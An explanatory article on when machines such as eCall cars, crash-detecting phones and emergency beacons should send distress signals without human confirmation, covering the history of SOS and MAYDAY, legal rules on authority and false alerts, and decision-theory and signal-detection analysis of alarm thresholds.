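# When Machines Should Send Distress Signals Without Human Confirmation

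## What does it mean for a machine to call for help on its own?

An automatic alarm is a call for help that a machine sends without anyone triggering it. Aircraft, cars, phones, watches and emergency radio beacons can all send one. In Latvia, a car carrying a man and his five-year-old child ended up in a ditch and placed an emergency call by itself. Only the child answered the dispatcher, saying that the car was in a ditch and that the father was asleep and did not react. Crews found the car and rescued the child and the unconscious father. The story comes from Jauns.lv's *Piecus gadus vecs bērns ar šīs pogas palīdzību izglāba tēva dzīvību*, a news report on emergency calls to the country's State Fire and Rescue Service.

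The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human used to do. A machine that calls an ambulance on its own fits that definition, but the case is unusual because the person whose job it takes over may be unable to do that job or to supervise the machine.

### The five steps of an alarm

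The Latvian car used eCall, the emergency call system that the European Union has required in newly approved types of cars and vans since 31 March 2018. Its alarm went through five steps that every automatic alarm has in some form: sensing, deciding, sending, verifying and responding.

Sensing is measurement. According to Volvo Cars' *Automatic collision alarm with eCall*, a Volvo's alarm depends on whether a collision reaches the level that sets off the airbags or seatbelt tensioners. Reed (2025), in *Spoiler Alert*, a review of eCall for a British motoring research charity, adds sudden changes in the state of the car, such as the fuel pump shutting off. The machine's logic then decides by comparing the measurement with a trigger, the condition that starts an alarm. The distinction between sensing and deciding is useful because an accelerometer can measure a jolt accurately while the logic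 draws the wrong conclusion about what the jolt was.

According to the European Commission, the car then dials 112, the European emergency number, opens a voice line to the emergency call centre and transmits the time, its position and its direction of travel. Reed says this data message can be at most 140 bytes, which is enough to include the vehicle's identity, its last three locations and the number of fastened seatbelts as well. If everyone aboard is unconscious, the dispatcher has only this data to work from.

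Verification is the check people make after the alarm has gone out. In Latvia, the dispatcher tries at once to speak to the people in the car. The dispatcher closes the call if they answer and need nothing, but passes the details on if nobody answers, so a crew can go and look. National Highways, which runs England's main roads, tells drivers that their vehicle details will go to the police automatically if they cannot respond to the 999 operator.

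Response covers everything from the dispatch of a crew to the rescue itself. Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of the eCall System in Finland*, divide the same chain into the time before anyone notifies the emergency centre, the time the centre takes to process the call, the time the crew takes to leave, and the drive. eCall mainly shortens the time before notification. It does not make the ambulance drive faster, so the value of an automatic alarm depends heavily on how long the crash would otherwise have gone unreported.

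### Three designs, and what each makes of silence

Designs differ in the role they give a person in the deciding step. Under confirmation first, the machine sends nothing until a person agrees. Under a countdown with veto, the machine announces that it will send the alarm and does so unless a person cancels in time. Under immediate sending, the machine sends the alarm as soon as the measurements meet the trigger.

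eCall sends immediately, and the occupants cannot take the call back: Kia's *Automatic accident reporting*, a page of the maker's owner's manual, warns that pressing the SOS button will not hang up an automatic call, which lasts until the emergency officer disconnects. The Apple Watch has a countdown. After it detects a crash and alerts the wearer, it contacts the emergency services if the wearer does not respond for 10 seconds, according to Guessing Headlights' *Wearable Tech Saves Driver Trapped Upside Down on Hillside After Crash*. The same watch would be a confirmation-first device if the default ran the other way and ten seconds of silence ended the matter.

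| Design | Person is well | Person is unconscious | Person is conscious but cannot reach the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation first | No alarm, unless the person agrees by mistake | No alarm | No alarm |
| Countdown with veto | No alarm if the person notices and cancels; otherwise a needless one | Alarm after the countdown | Alarm after the countdown |
| Immediate sending | Needless alarm, which the operator must sort out | Alarm at once, with nobody on the line | Alarm at once, and the person may be able to speak to the operator |

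Requiring confirmation before a machine calls for help always fails when the casualty is unconscious, because an unconscious person cannot confirm.

The person who is awake but cannot reach the device is easier to forget. In July 2026 a car crashed before dawn near Coristanco, in Galicia, Spain, and alerted the 112 centre. Operators spoke to the driver, who said he was trapped, and firefighters freed him. El Correo Gallego's *El sistema eCall permite localizar a un conductor atrapado tras un accidente* (2026) adds that the ambulance service already knew of the crash and had a vehicle on the way, so the open voice line may have helped more than the alert. Two Swedish motorcyclists in Wales were in a worse position after a crash threw the passenger onto the opposite carriageway and left both lying on the road with serious pelvic and leg injuries, according to Highways News' *eCall benefits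 highlighted as injured motorcyclists rescued after bike sent SOS alert*. Their motorcycle detected the impact and sent the call.

There are similar cases with phones. Natalia Sidorska's car rolled 330 feet down a Welsh mountainside in June 2025 and burst into flames moments after she got out. She found out only later that her iPhone had raised a crash alert, according to Highways News' *One life saved, one wasted call-out*. A phone that required her confirmation would not have sent the alert.

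The case against sending without consent rests on the left-hand column of the table, the people who are well. Interia's *Mercedes sam wezwał policję. Kierowca miał prawie 1,5 promila* reports that in November 2026 a Mercedes hit a kerb in the Polish city of Gdynia, and its eCall brought the police to a driver with a blood alcohol level of almost 1.5 per mille and two driving bans. That driver would presumably have cancelled any countdown. Whether this counts against immediate sending or in favour of it depends on whose safety one has in mind, since only the person in the car can veto the call, even when other people on the road are at risk. My Radio Place's *OnStar System Alerts YCSO to Remote Crash* describes a man who crashed his 4x4 on a rough forest road in Arizona the same month and was picked up by helicopter after the car sent an alert. He was uninjured but stranded, so it would be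 odd to call the flight a waste.

Confirmation first and countdown with veto can use the same hardware and show the same prompt. They differ only when nobody answers, in which case confirmation first sends nothing and countdown with veto sends the signal. Silence doesn't reliably show whether someone needs help, because the person may be unconscious or trapped, or may simply have a phone in a bag and have noticed nothing. Immediate sending leaves this problem to a dispatcher, who hears an open line with no voice on it and has to decide what that means.

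### Levels of automation

Engineers faced these choices long before phones could detect crashes. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers might share the remote control of undersea vehicles, and introduced a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. Alarms fall in the middle of the scale. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. These levels correspond closely to confirmation first, countdown with veto and immediate sending.

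*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the idea by splitting a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each part to a different degree. In these terms, the three alarm designs differ mainly in who decides whether to call for help, and hardly at all in how they sense or transmit.

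The scale fits alarms imperfectly, though. It assumes a human supervisor who is awake and paying attention. That is reasonable for an operator steering an undersea vehicle remotely, but somebody in a wrecked car may be unconscious or dazed. A step up the scale also takes away only part of the human control over an alarm. When a machine sends a signal immediately, the casualty loses the choice, but a dispatcher still decides whether anyone sets out. People also have a chance to correct an automatic alert from an airliner after it is sent. Some airliners now carry an ELT(DT), a distress beacon that can start transmitting in flight, before a crash, when onboard logic detects trouble. *Nuisance Alerts from Distress Tracking Systems* (2025), a bulletin from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, explains that an indicator on the flight deck shows the crew that an alert is going out,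 and that air traffic controllers may contact the crew to ask whether the aircraft really is in distress.

Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes human work and does not merely replace it. The Latvian dispatcher is an example. A dispatcher ordinarily listens to someone who has decided to call, but after an automatic alarm has to question people who may not know that a call is under way.

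### False alarms and misses

An alarm system can send a false alarm when nobody needs help, or it can miss a real emergency. A more sensitive trigger generally produces fewer misses and more false alarms, and choosing how sensitive to make it is a separate problem.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms, which leave a record at the emergency centre, because nobody knows about a miss until somebody finds it. Reed describes a Volkswagen Tiguan that ran off a slip road near Cardiff at about two in the morning on 4 March 2023 and lay among trees, out of sight of the road, for about 46 hours. Three of the people inside died and two were seriously injured. The car dated from 2016 and had no eCall, so no alarm system failed, but the case suggests how serious the consequences of a miss can be. Reed adds that nobody will ever know whether an earlier call would have saved a life.

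False alarms are hard to define, and the definition affects how many are counted. Mesimäki and colleagues treat an eCall as valid if it led to a dispatch or the emergency centre classed it as a real emergency, and on that basis 55.3% of automatic eCalls in Finland were unnecessary. Reed's figure for Britain is about a third, but Reed counts a call as genuine if the operator who answers 999 calls connected it to an emergency service, which would include a call that sent police to an empty lay-by. Some of the gap between the two countries may therefore come from the different definitions.

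Both sources also count manual calls, which people make by pressing the SOS button. These made up more than 85% of British eCalls in 2024, and in Finland 94.0% of them were unnecessary. Mesimäki and colleagues report that 80.6% of all eCalls were unnecessary, but that figure mostly reflects manual calls rather than automatic alarms.

The simplest cause of false alarms is a faulty detector. Water in the electronics or a flat car battery can make the system call for help when nothing has happened. Reed notes that flat batteries contribute to the increase in eCalls in winter. Better equipment and maintenance can prevent these false alarms.

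Better equipment cannot prevent false alarms that come from accurate readings of harmless events. A car that takes a speed bump too fast may undergo forces above the crash threshold. Highways News, alongside its account of Sidorska's rescue, described a case in which Derbyshire police answered a phone's crash alert and found that someone had been driving a mobility scooter over a bumpy field. The phone may have measured the bumps accurately, but it had no way to determine that they were harmless, which the rider could have confirmed in a second. These errors are the strongest argument for asking a person first.

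People can also trigger alerts by mishandling equipment. The older kind of fixed aircraft beacon doesn't start transmitting until 50 seconds after activation, whereas an ELT(DT) transmits almost instantly, and EASA warns that test habits from the older beacon now set off real alerts. Mechanics can also trigger the distress logic without touching the beacon if they put an aircraft on jacks, simulate flight for an unrelated test and then switch off the wrong unit. In cars, the design is partly to blame. Reed found that owners of certain versions of the Vauxhall Corsa change the privacy settings by pressing the breakdown and SOS buttons together, so a driver who misses the breakdown button calls the emergency services by mistake.

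### Who receives the alarm

How much harm an error does also depends on who receives the alarm. People nearby, alerted by a horn or flashing hazard lights, can look for themselves, so a false alarm takes them only a glance to check. Rescue services cannot see the scene, whether the alarm reaches them directly or through a private call centre, and if nobody answers they have to send a crew to find out. A public alarm, such as a siren or a message to every phone in a district, is meant to make a great many people act at once, with no dispatcher in between to catch a mistake.

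An alarm meant for one recipient cannot replace an alarm meant for another. On 22 November 2026 a Buick hit a deer on Interstate 25 in Colorado and stopped, partly blocking a lane. An airbag deployed and set off OnStar, the car's built-in emergency service. About four minutes later, according to state patrol timings in Denver7's *A deer, a disabled SUV and a fiery I-25 crash*, another car ran into the Buick. Both caught fire, and three people were seriously injured, including a two-year-old girl. The alarm was genuine and prompt, but an alert to a remote call centre does not warn the next driver. Conversely, Reed points out that a broken-down car at a busy junction, with its occupants safely out of it, may be a false alarm for the ambulance service but an urgent matter for the road operator.

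A missed emergency harms the person at the scene, while a false alarm takes up rescuers' time and, as EASA warns, may delay the handling of genuine alerts, which puts people in trouble elsewhere at risk. The designer can let the person at the scene decide whether to call for help, as long as that person can answer. When no answer comes, the designer has in effect already decided, perhaps years earlier, by choosing how the machine responds to silence. That choice depends on who should bear the risk of error when there is no one to ask.

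## What do the standard distress signals mean, and who may send them?

A distress signal means that someone is in grave and imminent danger and needs help at once. Machines depend more heavily than people on signals with agreed meanings, because a machine can send only what its designer built into it, often to a receiver who cannot ask what it meant. Most of these signals, and most of the rules about who may send them, are older than automatic alarms.

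### SOS and the use of a fixed pattern

SOS consists of three short signals, three long ones and three short ones, sent by sound, light or radio. Radio operators send it as a single group, without the pauses that normally separate letters in Morse code. The *International Radio Regulations 1947*, then the worldwide rules, generally limited operators to 16 words a minute in distress traffic. At that speed, SOS takes about 1.7 seconds to send.

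Governments adopted the SOS pattern and agreed to give it priority at a conference in Berlin in 1906, according to *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)*, a history page from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The regulation, which earlyradiohistory.us reproduces in English and French, gives the signal only as dots and dashes, not letters, so "save our souls" must be a later invention. From 1 July 1908, when the convention took effect, any station that heard the signal had to stop its own traffic until the emergency traffic was over. It also had to answer, unless the ship had called one particular station.

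The Marconi company had already given its operators a distress call, CQD, in 1904. Operators opened routine calls to all stations with CQ, so anyone who lost the D to static would have heard what sounded like a routine call. The Berlin pattern, SOS, avoids that problem. It is also the same backwards as forwards, and a listener who tunes in halfway through only has to wait for the next repetition.

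Because of these properties, a timer or a notched wheel can send the pattern, and a receiver can identify it by measuring durations, without interpreting language. But the pattern doesn't include the details a rescuer needs next. Under the 1947 rules, the operator followed it with a message giving the ship's name, its position, the nature of the trouble and the help requested, and then sent two dashes of about ten seconds each so that direction-finding stations could take a bearing.

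### MAYDAY and the other signals

MAYDAY, from the French *m'aider*, is the spoken equivalent of SOS, which governments adopted for voice radio in 1927. The caller says it three times and then identifies the ship or aircraft. Two signals rank below it. PAN PAN, from *panne*, a breakdown, introduces a very urgent message about the safety of a vessel or a person, and SÉCURITÉ introduces a navigational or weather warning. The 1947 regulations put radio traffic into nine classes of priority, with distress first, urgency second, safety third and government telegrams seventh.

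Choosing between the signals takes judgement. A ship whose engine has stopped in open water may need to send only PAN PAN, while the same failure near rocks in an onshore wind may well justify MAYDAY. A machine can play a recording of either word, but an engine sensor gives the same reading in both cases, so that reading alone cannot determine which signal to send.

Annex IV of the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (1972), usually called the COLREGs, lists the distress signals for ships. They include gunshots about a minute apart, continuous sounding of a fog signal, red flares, orange smoke, flames on the vessel, SOS by any method, MAYDAY by radio, the flags N and C, slowly raising and lowering outstretched arms, digital distress alerts and the signals of emergency beacons. The list does not require a human sender. Although only a person can give the arm signal,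 a beacon can transmit with nobody near it, and a ship can catch fire without anyone aboard meaning to signal.

Other signals belong to a particular place or piece of equipment, and they differ a good deal in how much they convey.

| Signal | Form | What the receiver learns besides "distress" |
|---|---|---|
| Alpine signal | Six whistles, shouts or flashes in a minute, then a minute's pause, repeated; rescuers answer with three a minute | Roughly where it comes from |
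| Transponder code 7700 | A four-digit code that an aircraft's transponder sends in reply to radar | Which aircraft on the radar screen has the emergency |
| Digital selective calling | A digital message on a reserved radio channel, which other ships' radios watch for | The ship's identity and position, sometimes the nature of the distress |
| 406 MHz beacon message | A digital code that satellites pick up and forward | At least the identity of the ship, aircraft or person |

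Under the ordinary procedure, a pilot selects code 7700 by hand. The same code covers an engine fire and a passenger's heart attack, so a controller knows at once that something is wrong but has to ask what it is.

With digital selective calling, a person decides whether to send a distress alert, and the equipment fills in most of the message. *Equipment Requirements for Ship Stations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the US rules for passenger ships and for cargo ships of 300 tons and over. Passenger ships must have a distress panel where the crew steers the ship, with one button for all the radios or one for each, and some protection against accidental pressing. The alert automatically includes the ship's position, which the crew must enter by hand at least every four hours if the ship has no navigation receiver.

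Some beacons can start transmitting without anyone pressing a button. The European Radiocommunications Committee's *Handling and Usage of Emergency Position Indicating Radio Beacon (EPIRB)* (2001), a report on false alerts, divides marine beacons into those that start either automatically or manually and those that start only manually. Older beacons on 121.5 MHz transmitted no coded information, so a rescuer who received a signal could not tell whose it was. This is a serious weakness when a beacon may have started automatically, because there may be no one to ask.

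### A light that flashes SOS

US boat owners can carry an electric light instead of flares as their distress signal at night. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Signal requirements* requires the light to flash SOS automatically, so a frightened person doesn't have to remember Morse code. Short flashes last a third of a second and long ones a full second, with a third of a second of darkness between the flashes of a letter, two seconds between letters and three seconds before the next SOS. Each cycle takes 14 seconds, so the light sends SOS just over four times a minute.

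The two-second gaps break SOS into three separate letters, contrary to radio practice. The drafters may have chosen the slower spacing to make the flashes easier for untrained observers to read, but this is a guess. Practical Sailor's *Distress Flares Go Electric* reports a test of newer lights built to another standard, RTCM 1320.0, which also flashed SOS, but faster and in two colours. SOS therefore exists in several versions, and a device that recognised one by its timing could miss the others.

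A person has to switch the distress light on. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Manufacturer certification and labeling* (2014) requires the light to bear the words "For Emergency Use Only" and the manufacturer to certify that it complies. The U.S. Coast Guard Auxiliary's *Electronic Flares* adds that the Coast Guard does not physically approve anything itself.

### A bell for the off-duty operator

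The radiotelegraph alarm signal automated the receiving end, but an operator on the ship in trouble still had to start the alarm. Many ships had only one radio operator, so nobody aboard would hear a distress call while the operator slept. A receiver called an "auto alarm" monitored the distress frequency and rang bells to fetch the operator. The History of Science Museum in Oxford, which has one of Marconi's receivers, dates the first sets to about 1919 and considers the loss of the *Titanic* the likely reason for them.

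That operator sent twelve four-second dashes, one second apart, which took a minute. Under the *International Radio Regulations 1947*, their only purpose was to set off automatic receivers before a distress call or an urgent cyclone warning. They were hard to confuse with ordinary traffic because each was nearly 18 times as long as a Morse dash sent at 16 words a minute, which lasts less than a quarter of a second.

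The US Federal Communications Commission's *Technical requirements for radiotelegraph auto alarm receiver* required a receiver to respond to four consecutive dashes of between 3.5 and 6 seconds, with gaps of up to 1.5 seconds, and not to respond to dashes shorter than 3.33 seconds or longer than 6.31. The tolerance was useful because some operators timed the dashes by hand, using a clock with a sweep second hand. Sending twelve dashes also allowed for interference, because if static spoiled any two of them, at least four good ones in a row remained.

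Engineers took years to make the alarm bells ring only when they should. Haycock, in *Alarm Signal for Ships*, a 1928 New Zealand newspaper column, described nearly five years of trials at sea. The main difficulties were the risk of false calls and sets that failed to respond through interference. Haycock reported that the makers had overcome both, but the supplier had provided the description. Engineers were still working on the problem in the 1950s. According to *Auto alarm systems*, a US patent from that decade, a set with its sensitivity too high would light its warning lamp whenever static lasted 3.5 seconds or more. If the sensitivity was too low, the set might miss a distant ship.

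Higher sensitivity could increase both false warnings and missed alarms, which complicates the usual trade-off between them. According to the patent, static on a high setting tended to stretch the dashes of a genuine signal and fill the gaps between them, so the receiver could reject a real alarm because its timing was wrong. The bell, unlike the lamp, needed four good dashes in a row. Neither Haycock nor the patent gives a rate of false calls, so it is hard to know how often operators got out of bed unnecessarily.

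The Marconi set in Haycock's column was designed to ring even without a distress signal if a valve burned out or the battery ran down, and the 1947 regulations required every such receiver to give warning of a fault. The bell could wake the operator needlessly, but it kept the ship from sailing on with a dead receiver that everyone believed was working. Ships used the system until satellite and digital calling replaced Morse in 1999 and 2000.

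### What counts as distress

Under the 1947 regulations, a distress signal means that the ship, aircraft or vehicle sending it faces grave and imminent danger and "requests immediate assistance". The current US rules for ships use "requires immediate assistance" instead, and apply to a person as well as to a vessel. An unconscious crew can require help without requesting it, so "requires" fits an automatic alarm much better.

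The search and rescue conventions define distress from the rescuers' side, as a phase of an incident. Under the International Convention on Maritime Search and Rescue (1979), the distress phase applies when there is "reasonable certainty" that a person, vessel or other craft is in grave and imminent danger and requires immediate assistance. Annex 12 to the Chicago Convention, the aviation counterpart, has nearly the same definition for an aircraft and its occupants. Milder phases, called uncertainty and alert, can come first. A rescue coordination centre can also declare the distress phase without receiving any signal, for example when a vessel is overdue and repeated attempts to contact it have failed.

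These definitions do not require a human sender, or any sender, though whether a craft with nobody aboard can be in distress is a separate question. They do require reasonable certainty, and beacon signals have not always provided much of it. The European Radiocommunications Committee reported that of the 5,258 alerts on 406 MHz in 1999 whose nature rescuers had established, 425 (about 8%) were real. Those figures are old, but they suggest that the legal definition of distress is a poor guide to when a machine should transmit. A beacon that had to wait for reasonable certainty would often wait too long, and the rescue centre exists partly to resolve the doubt.

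### Whose authority?

The rule on who may authorize a distress call causes the most trouble for automatic alarms. Under the *International Radio Regulations 1947*, an operator needed permission from the master, or whoever else was in charge of the craft, before sending a distress call. Current US rules for ships repeat this requirement for digital and satellite alerts. Taken literally, it means that a person must decide to send the alert before the radio transmits it.

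Yet the same US rules require ships to carry a satellite beacon that can float free if the ship sinks and activate itself once afloat, by which time the master may be in a lifeboat or dead.

One way to reconcile the general rule about authority with the specific rule about beacons is to say that a master who goes to sea with a working beacon has already agreed that it may transmit if the ship goes down. A lawyer might instead treat the beacon rule as an exception to the general one. The choice makes little difference in a real sinking but matters more after a false alarm. A master who authorised the beacon in advance has arguably accepted responsibility for its mistakes too, whereas if the beacon rule is an exception, nobody authorised the alert. The Code of Federal Regulations does not settle the question.

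Advance authority has a loose precedent. Under the 1947 regulations, crews had to set the radio for continuous transmission, if circumstances permitted, immediately before a crash landing or before abandoning a ship or aircraft. A person decided to send the signal, and the equipment kept sending it after that person had left.

The rules also let one station call for help on behalf of another. Under current US rules, a station that learns of a vessel in distress must relay an alert if the vessel cannot send one itself, and must indicate that the relaying station is not the one in distress. It does not need the vessel's consent. This is probably the closest the older rules come to a car reporting its unconscious driver, although a relaying ship normally has someone in charge who can weigh the evidence first.

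Both the 1947 regulations and the US rules also leave a ship in distress free to use any means it has to attract attention and get help. That would excuse an irregular signal in a real emergency, but not a false alarm, since nobody was in distress.

### Misuse and penalties

Annex IV of the COLREGs forbids the use of its signals except to indicate distress and need of assistance. It also forbids other signals that people might confuse with them, so a manufacturer cannot freely use something close to SOS as a low-battery warning on a boat. The European committee's report similarly restricts marine beacons to emergencies.

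However, a ban on misuse assumes that someone is using the signal, and beacons can go off when nobody is using them. The same report lists one that went off in a rubbish dump because its owner had thrown it away with the battery inside, and another that started when it fell off a desk.

Criminal penalties for false distress signals also apply only to people who act knowingly. Section 325 of title 47 of the US Code prohibits knowingly transmitting a false distress signal or causing one to be transmitted. Under section 521 of title 14, anyone who knowingly and wilfully sends the Coast Guard a false distress message commits a felony and is liable for the costs of the response. A false alert from a genuine malfunction is therefore not a crime under either section, but a person who rigged a machine to send a hoax would still violate section 325 by causing the transmission.

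Under the FCC's rules, a ship's operator can face enforcement even for an unintentional false alert if nobody cancels it properly or if it is repeated. This suits machines better than a test of intention because it holds people responsible for what they do once they learn of the error. Preventing false alerts depends mostly on how beacons are designed and handled. The European Radiocommunications Committee recommended that manufacturers consider two-step activation, make accidental transmission impossible and make sure that a beacon gives a visible or audible signal when it is active.

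### Automatic calls to emergency numbers

A car or phone that calls the emergency services uses the same lines as any other caller, and the law on those lines developed separately from the law on distress signals. In the United States, the main federal rule is section 227 of title 47, part of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. It prohibits using an automatic dialling system or an artificial or prerecorded voice to call 911 and other emergency lines. Calls made for emergency purposes or with the called party's express consent are exempt.

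A recorded message that reports a genuine crash is therefore lawful. The status of a false alarm is less clear, because "made for emergency purposes" might describe what the system is for, which would exempt an honest mistake, or it might require an actual emergency. The FCC defines the phrase as covering calls made necessary in any situation affecting the health and safety of consumers, which does not clearly settle the question. The Supreme Court narrowed the other half of the prohibition, on automatic dialling systems, in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), holding that such a system must use a random or sequential number generator. A phone that can call 911 after a crash is not such a system merely because it dials on its own, so the restriction on artificial or recorded voices matters more to alarm makers.

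States add their own rules, mostly with burglar and fire alarms in mind. Section 7511 of Pennsylvania's crimes code requires written approval from a public safety agency before anyone sets an automatic dialling device to call its number. An owner commits an offence by allowing more than three false alarms within twelve months. The false-alarm limit applies whether or not anyone intended the call, and it allows for some errors, which is perhaps a more realistic way to regulate sensors than banning false alarms entirely.

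The European Union has authorised cars to call for help automatically. Regulation 2015/758 covers both manual and automatic eCalls. It requires a car to call when its sensors detect a "severe accident", without anyone in the car requesting help, but sets no numerical threshold for "severe". A 2014 decision obliged member states to equip their emergency call centres to handle eCalls. The EU's general telecommunications code of 2018, by contrast, describes an emergency communication as one between an end-user and a call centre, with the goal of requesting and receiving help, which fits an unconscious driver badly.

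## When is an alarm worth sending before anyone has confirmed it?

EU law sets no numerical threshold for a "severe accident", so someone has to choose one. Sensor data rarely shows for certain whether a person is in danger, so the designer has to decide how probable an emergency must be before an alarm does less harm than silence. Decision theory gives a formula for this probability that can be derived in a few lines.

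### The threshold

Suppose a device has just registered a jolt. Let p be the probability, given everything the sensors have recorded, that the emergency is real. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. If the device sends the alarm, it does harm only when there is no emergency, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_M. Sending is better when

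p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, and the device should call for help even when it is 98% likely that nothing is wrong. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the same rule for programs that classify things, and gives the example that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The harm from a miss and from a false alarm need not be measured in money, as long as both are on the same scale.

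The formula leaves out the crew's trip to a real crash. That is reasonable if somebody would eventually have found the casualty and called the same crew, because the trip happens either way and C_M is only the additional harm caused by the delay. If nobody would ever have called, the trip should be subtracted from C_M. C_M therefore depends a good deal on where the crash happens. It may be close to zero on a busy street where three people phone within a minute, and very large for a car like the one that lay unseen near Cardiff.

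Elkan found a mistake of this kind in the costs published with a well-known set of German loan data. They included a cost to the bank for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although no money moves in either case. The designer of an alarm would make a similar mistake by counting the crew's trip as a cost of false alarms but not of real ones, without checking whether the crew would have gone anyway.

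The derivation also assumes that p is accurate, that every miss is equally bad, that one alarm doesn't affect the consequences of the next, and that the device has nobody to ask. None of these assumptions is quite true, though the first is perhaps the easiest to fix. Elkan notes that some learning methods rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends choosing the threshold by testing on real data.

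### Why most alarms are false when emergencies are rare

Suppose a wearable device monitors its owner for falls and crashes. Real emergencies happen once in 100,000 device-days. The device detects 90% of them and triggers falsely once in 10,000 device-days. Over ten million device-days, it detects 90 of the 100 emergencies and triggers falsely about 1,000 times. Only 90 of the 1,090 alarms are real, so the positive predictive value is about 8%.

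Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in general form:

P(emergency given alarm) = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-trigger rate × (1 − base rate)).

With these numbers, the probability that an alarm signals a real emergency is 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.0001), or 8.3%. The alarm is strong evidence, because the device is 9,000 times as likely to trigger on a day with an emergency as on a day without one. But the odds against an emergency were 99,999 to 1 before it triggered, and dividing them by 9,000 still leaves odds of about 11 to 1 against.

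If the device sends every alarm immediately, it prevents 90 misses but sends 1,000 false alarms. This is better than having no device only if 90 × C_M > 1,000 × C_F, which means a miss must be more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would judge a miss to be that much worse when someone is bleeding on a hillside, but they might not when someone has fallen over in a crowded shop.

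Making the sensors more sensitive would barely help. If the device detected all 100 emergencies, 9% of its alarms would be real instead of 8%. Cutting false triggers to a tenth would raise the share from 8% to 47%. Aiming for the highest overall accuracy wouldn't help either, because a device that never called for help would be right on 99,999 days out of 100,000. Elkan describes a common learning method that has this flaw. When one kind of case is rare, it produces a classifier that puts everything in the common category.

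Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba made this argument about devices that warn drivers of an impending crash in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997). Engineers had built systems with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, but because collisions are so rare, the probability of a collision once the alarm had sounded (the posterior probability) could still be quite low. If anything, the argument applies more strongly to distress signals, because a distant dispatcher can't look up and check as a driver can.

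*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a more extreme case. US aviation officials considered a detector for plastic explosives in luggage that would catch 95% of bombs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. It would raise an estimated five million false alarms for each bomb it caught, which implies roughly one bomb in 95 million bags.

The base rate depends on who wears the device as much as on the device itself. If mountaineers bought the wearable and had one emergency per 1,000 device-days, about 90% of its alarms would be real with no change to the hardware. Elkan's formula for correcting p when the base rate changes is equivalent to multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones. It assumes that nothing else has changed, which is doubtful here because climbers probably jump and drop things more than office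 workers do.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is the standard way to tell whether the fault lies in the detector or in where somebody has set its trigger. Engineers developed it in 1954 for radio receivers picking signals out of noise. Green and Swets described a modified version in a 1966 book that led psychologists to apply it to many kinds of human decision (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000, *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*).

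The theory starts with a single scale of evidence, such as the force of a jolt. Emergencies tend to produce high readings and harmless events low ones, but the two ranges overlap, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. The detector's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. Its criterion is the reading at which it responds. Better sensors increase d′, while moving the criterion only reduces missed emergencies by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

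Swets and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with mammograms. A strict criterion might find 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of 100 healthy women, while a lenient one would find 95 and wrongly flag 50. On the usual assumption that both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is about 1.7 either way, so the radiologist is more willing to call a mammogram positive but no better at reading it. The invented wearable has a d′ of 5, far better than the mammogram, yet 92% of its alarms are false. Its false-alarm rate in signal detection is only one in 10,000, because that rate is the share of uneventful days on which the device sends an alarm. A dispatcher sees only the days when it sends one, so most of the alarms the dispatcher receives are false.

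Swets and colleagues also give the best place for the criterion, a result from the original work on radio. In the terms used here, the device should trigger when the reading is more likely in an emergency than in a harmless event by a factor of at least

((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (C_F / C_M).

This is the threshold for p, rewritten using Bayes' theorem. It is useful because it applies to the weakest reading that sets off the alarm, which can be much less likely to be real than the average alarm. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a jolt just strong enough to trigger the wearable is about 443 times as likely in an emergency as otherwise. Even so, fewer than one in 200 such jolts is a real emergency, compared with one in 12 of all alarms. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the device is well worth having, but its trigger is set too low. Raising the trigger to the optimal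 level would cut false alarms from 1,000 to about 520 and miss three of the 90 emergencies the device now detects.

In practice, people often keep the same criterion when conditions change. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose makers had chosen thresholds for screening donated blood. Clinics kept those thresholds when they began using the tests to diagnose patients, and the thresholds were the same for groups with estimated infection rates from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. If a false positive and a missed infection were equally harmful in every group, the optimal factor would have fallen from about 3,000 in the group with the lowest rate to nearly 1 in the group with the highest.

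The theory assumes that an emergency either exists or doesn't. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock point out that real signals are often a matter of degree. US rules define a conflict between aircraft in low-altitude cruise as separation of less than 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, but a controller may treat 8 miles as urgent when many aircraft are climbing and descending, and not worry about 6 in level flight. Parasuraman and colleagues propose giving each event a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For deciding when to send an alarm, it is simpler to give each level of severity its own probability and its own C_M and add up the products. The uninjured man stranded on a forest road in Arizona then adds to the case for sending an alarm, though less than an unconscious man would.

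### Asking the person

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) adds asking the user as a third option besides acting and doing nothing. Horvitz was working on LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar. Asking usually does less harm than acting when the user doesn't want help, but is usually a little worse than acting when they do. The program should therefore do nothing when the probability that the user wants help is below a lower threshold, act when it is above an upper one, and ask when it is in between.

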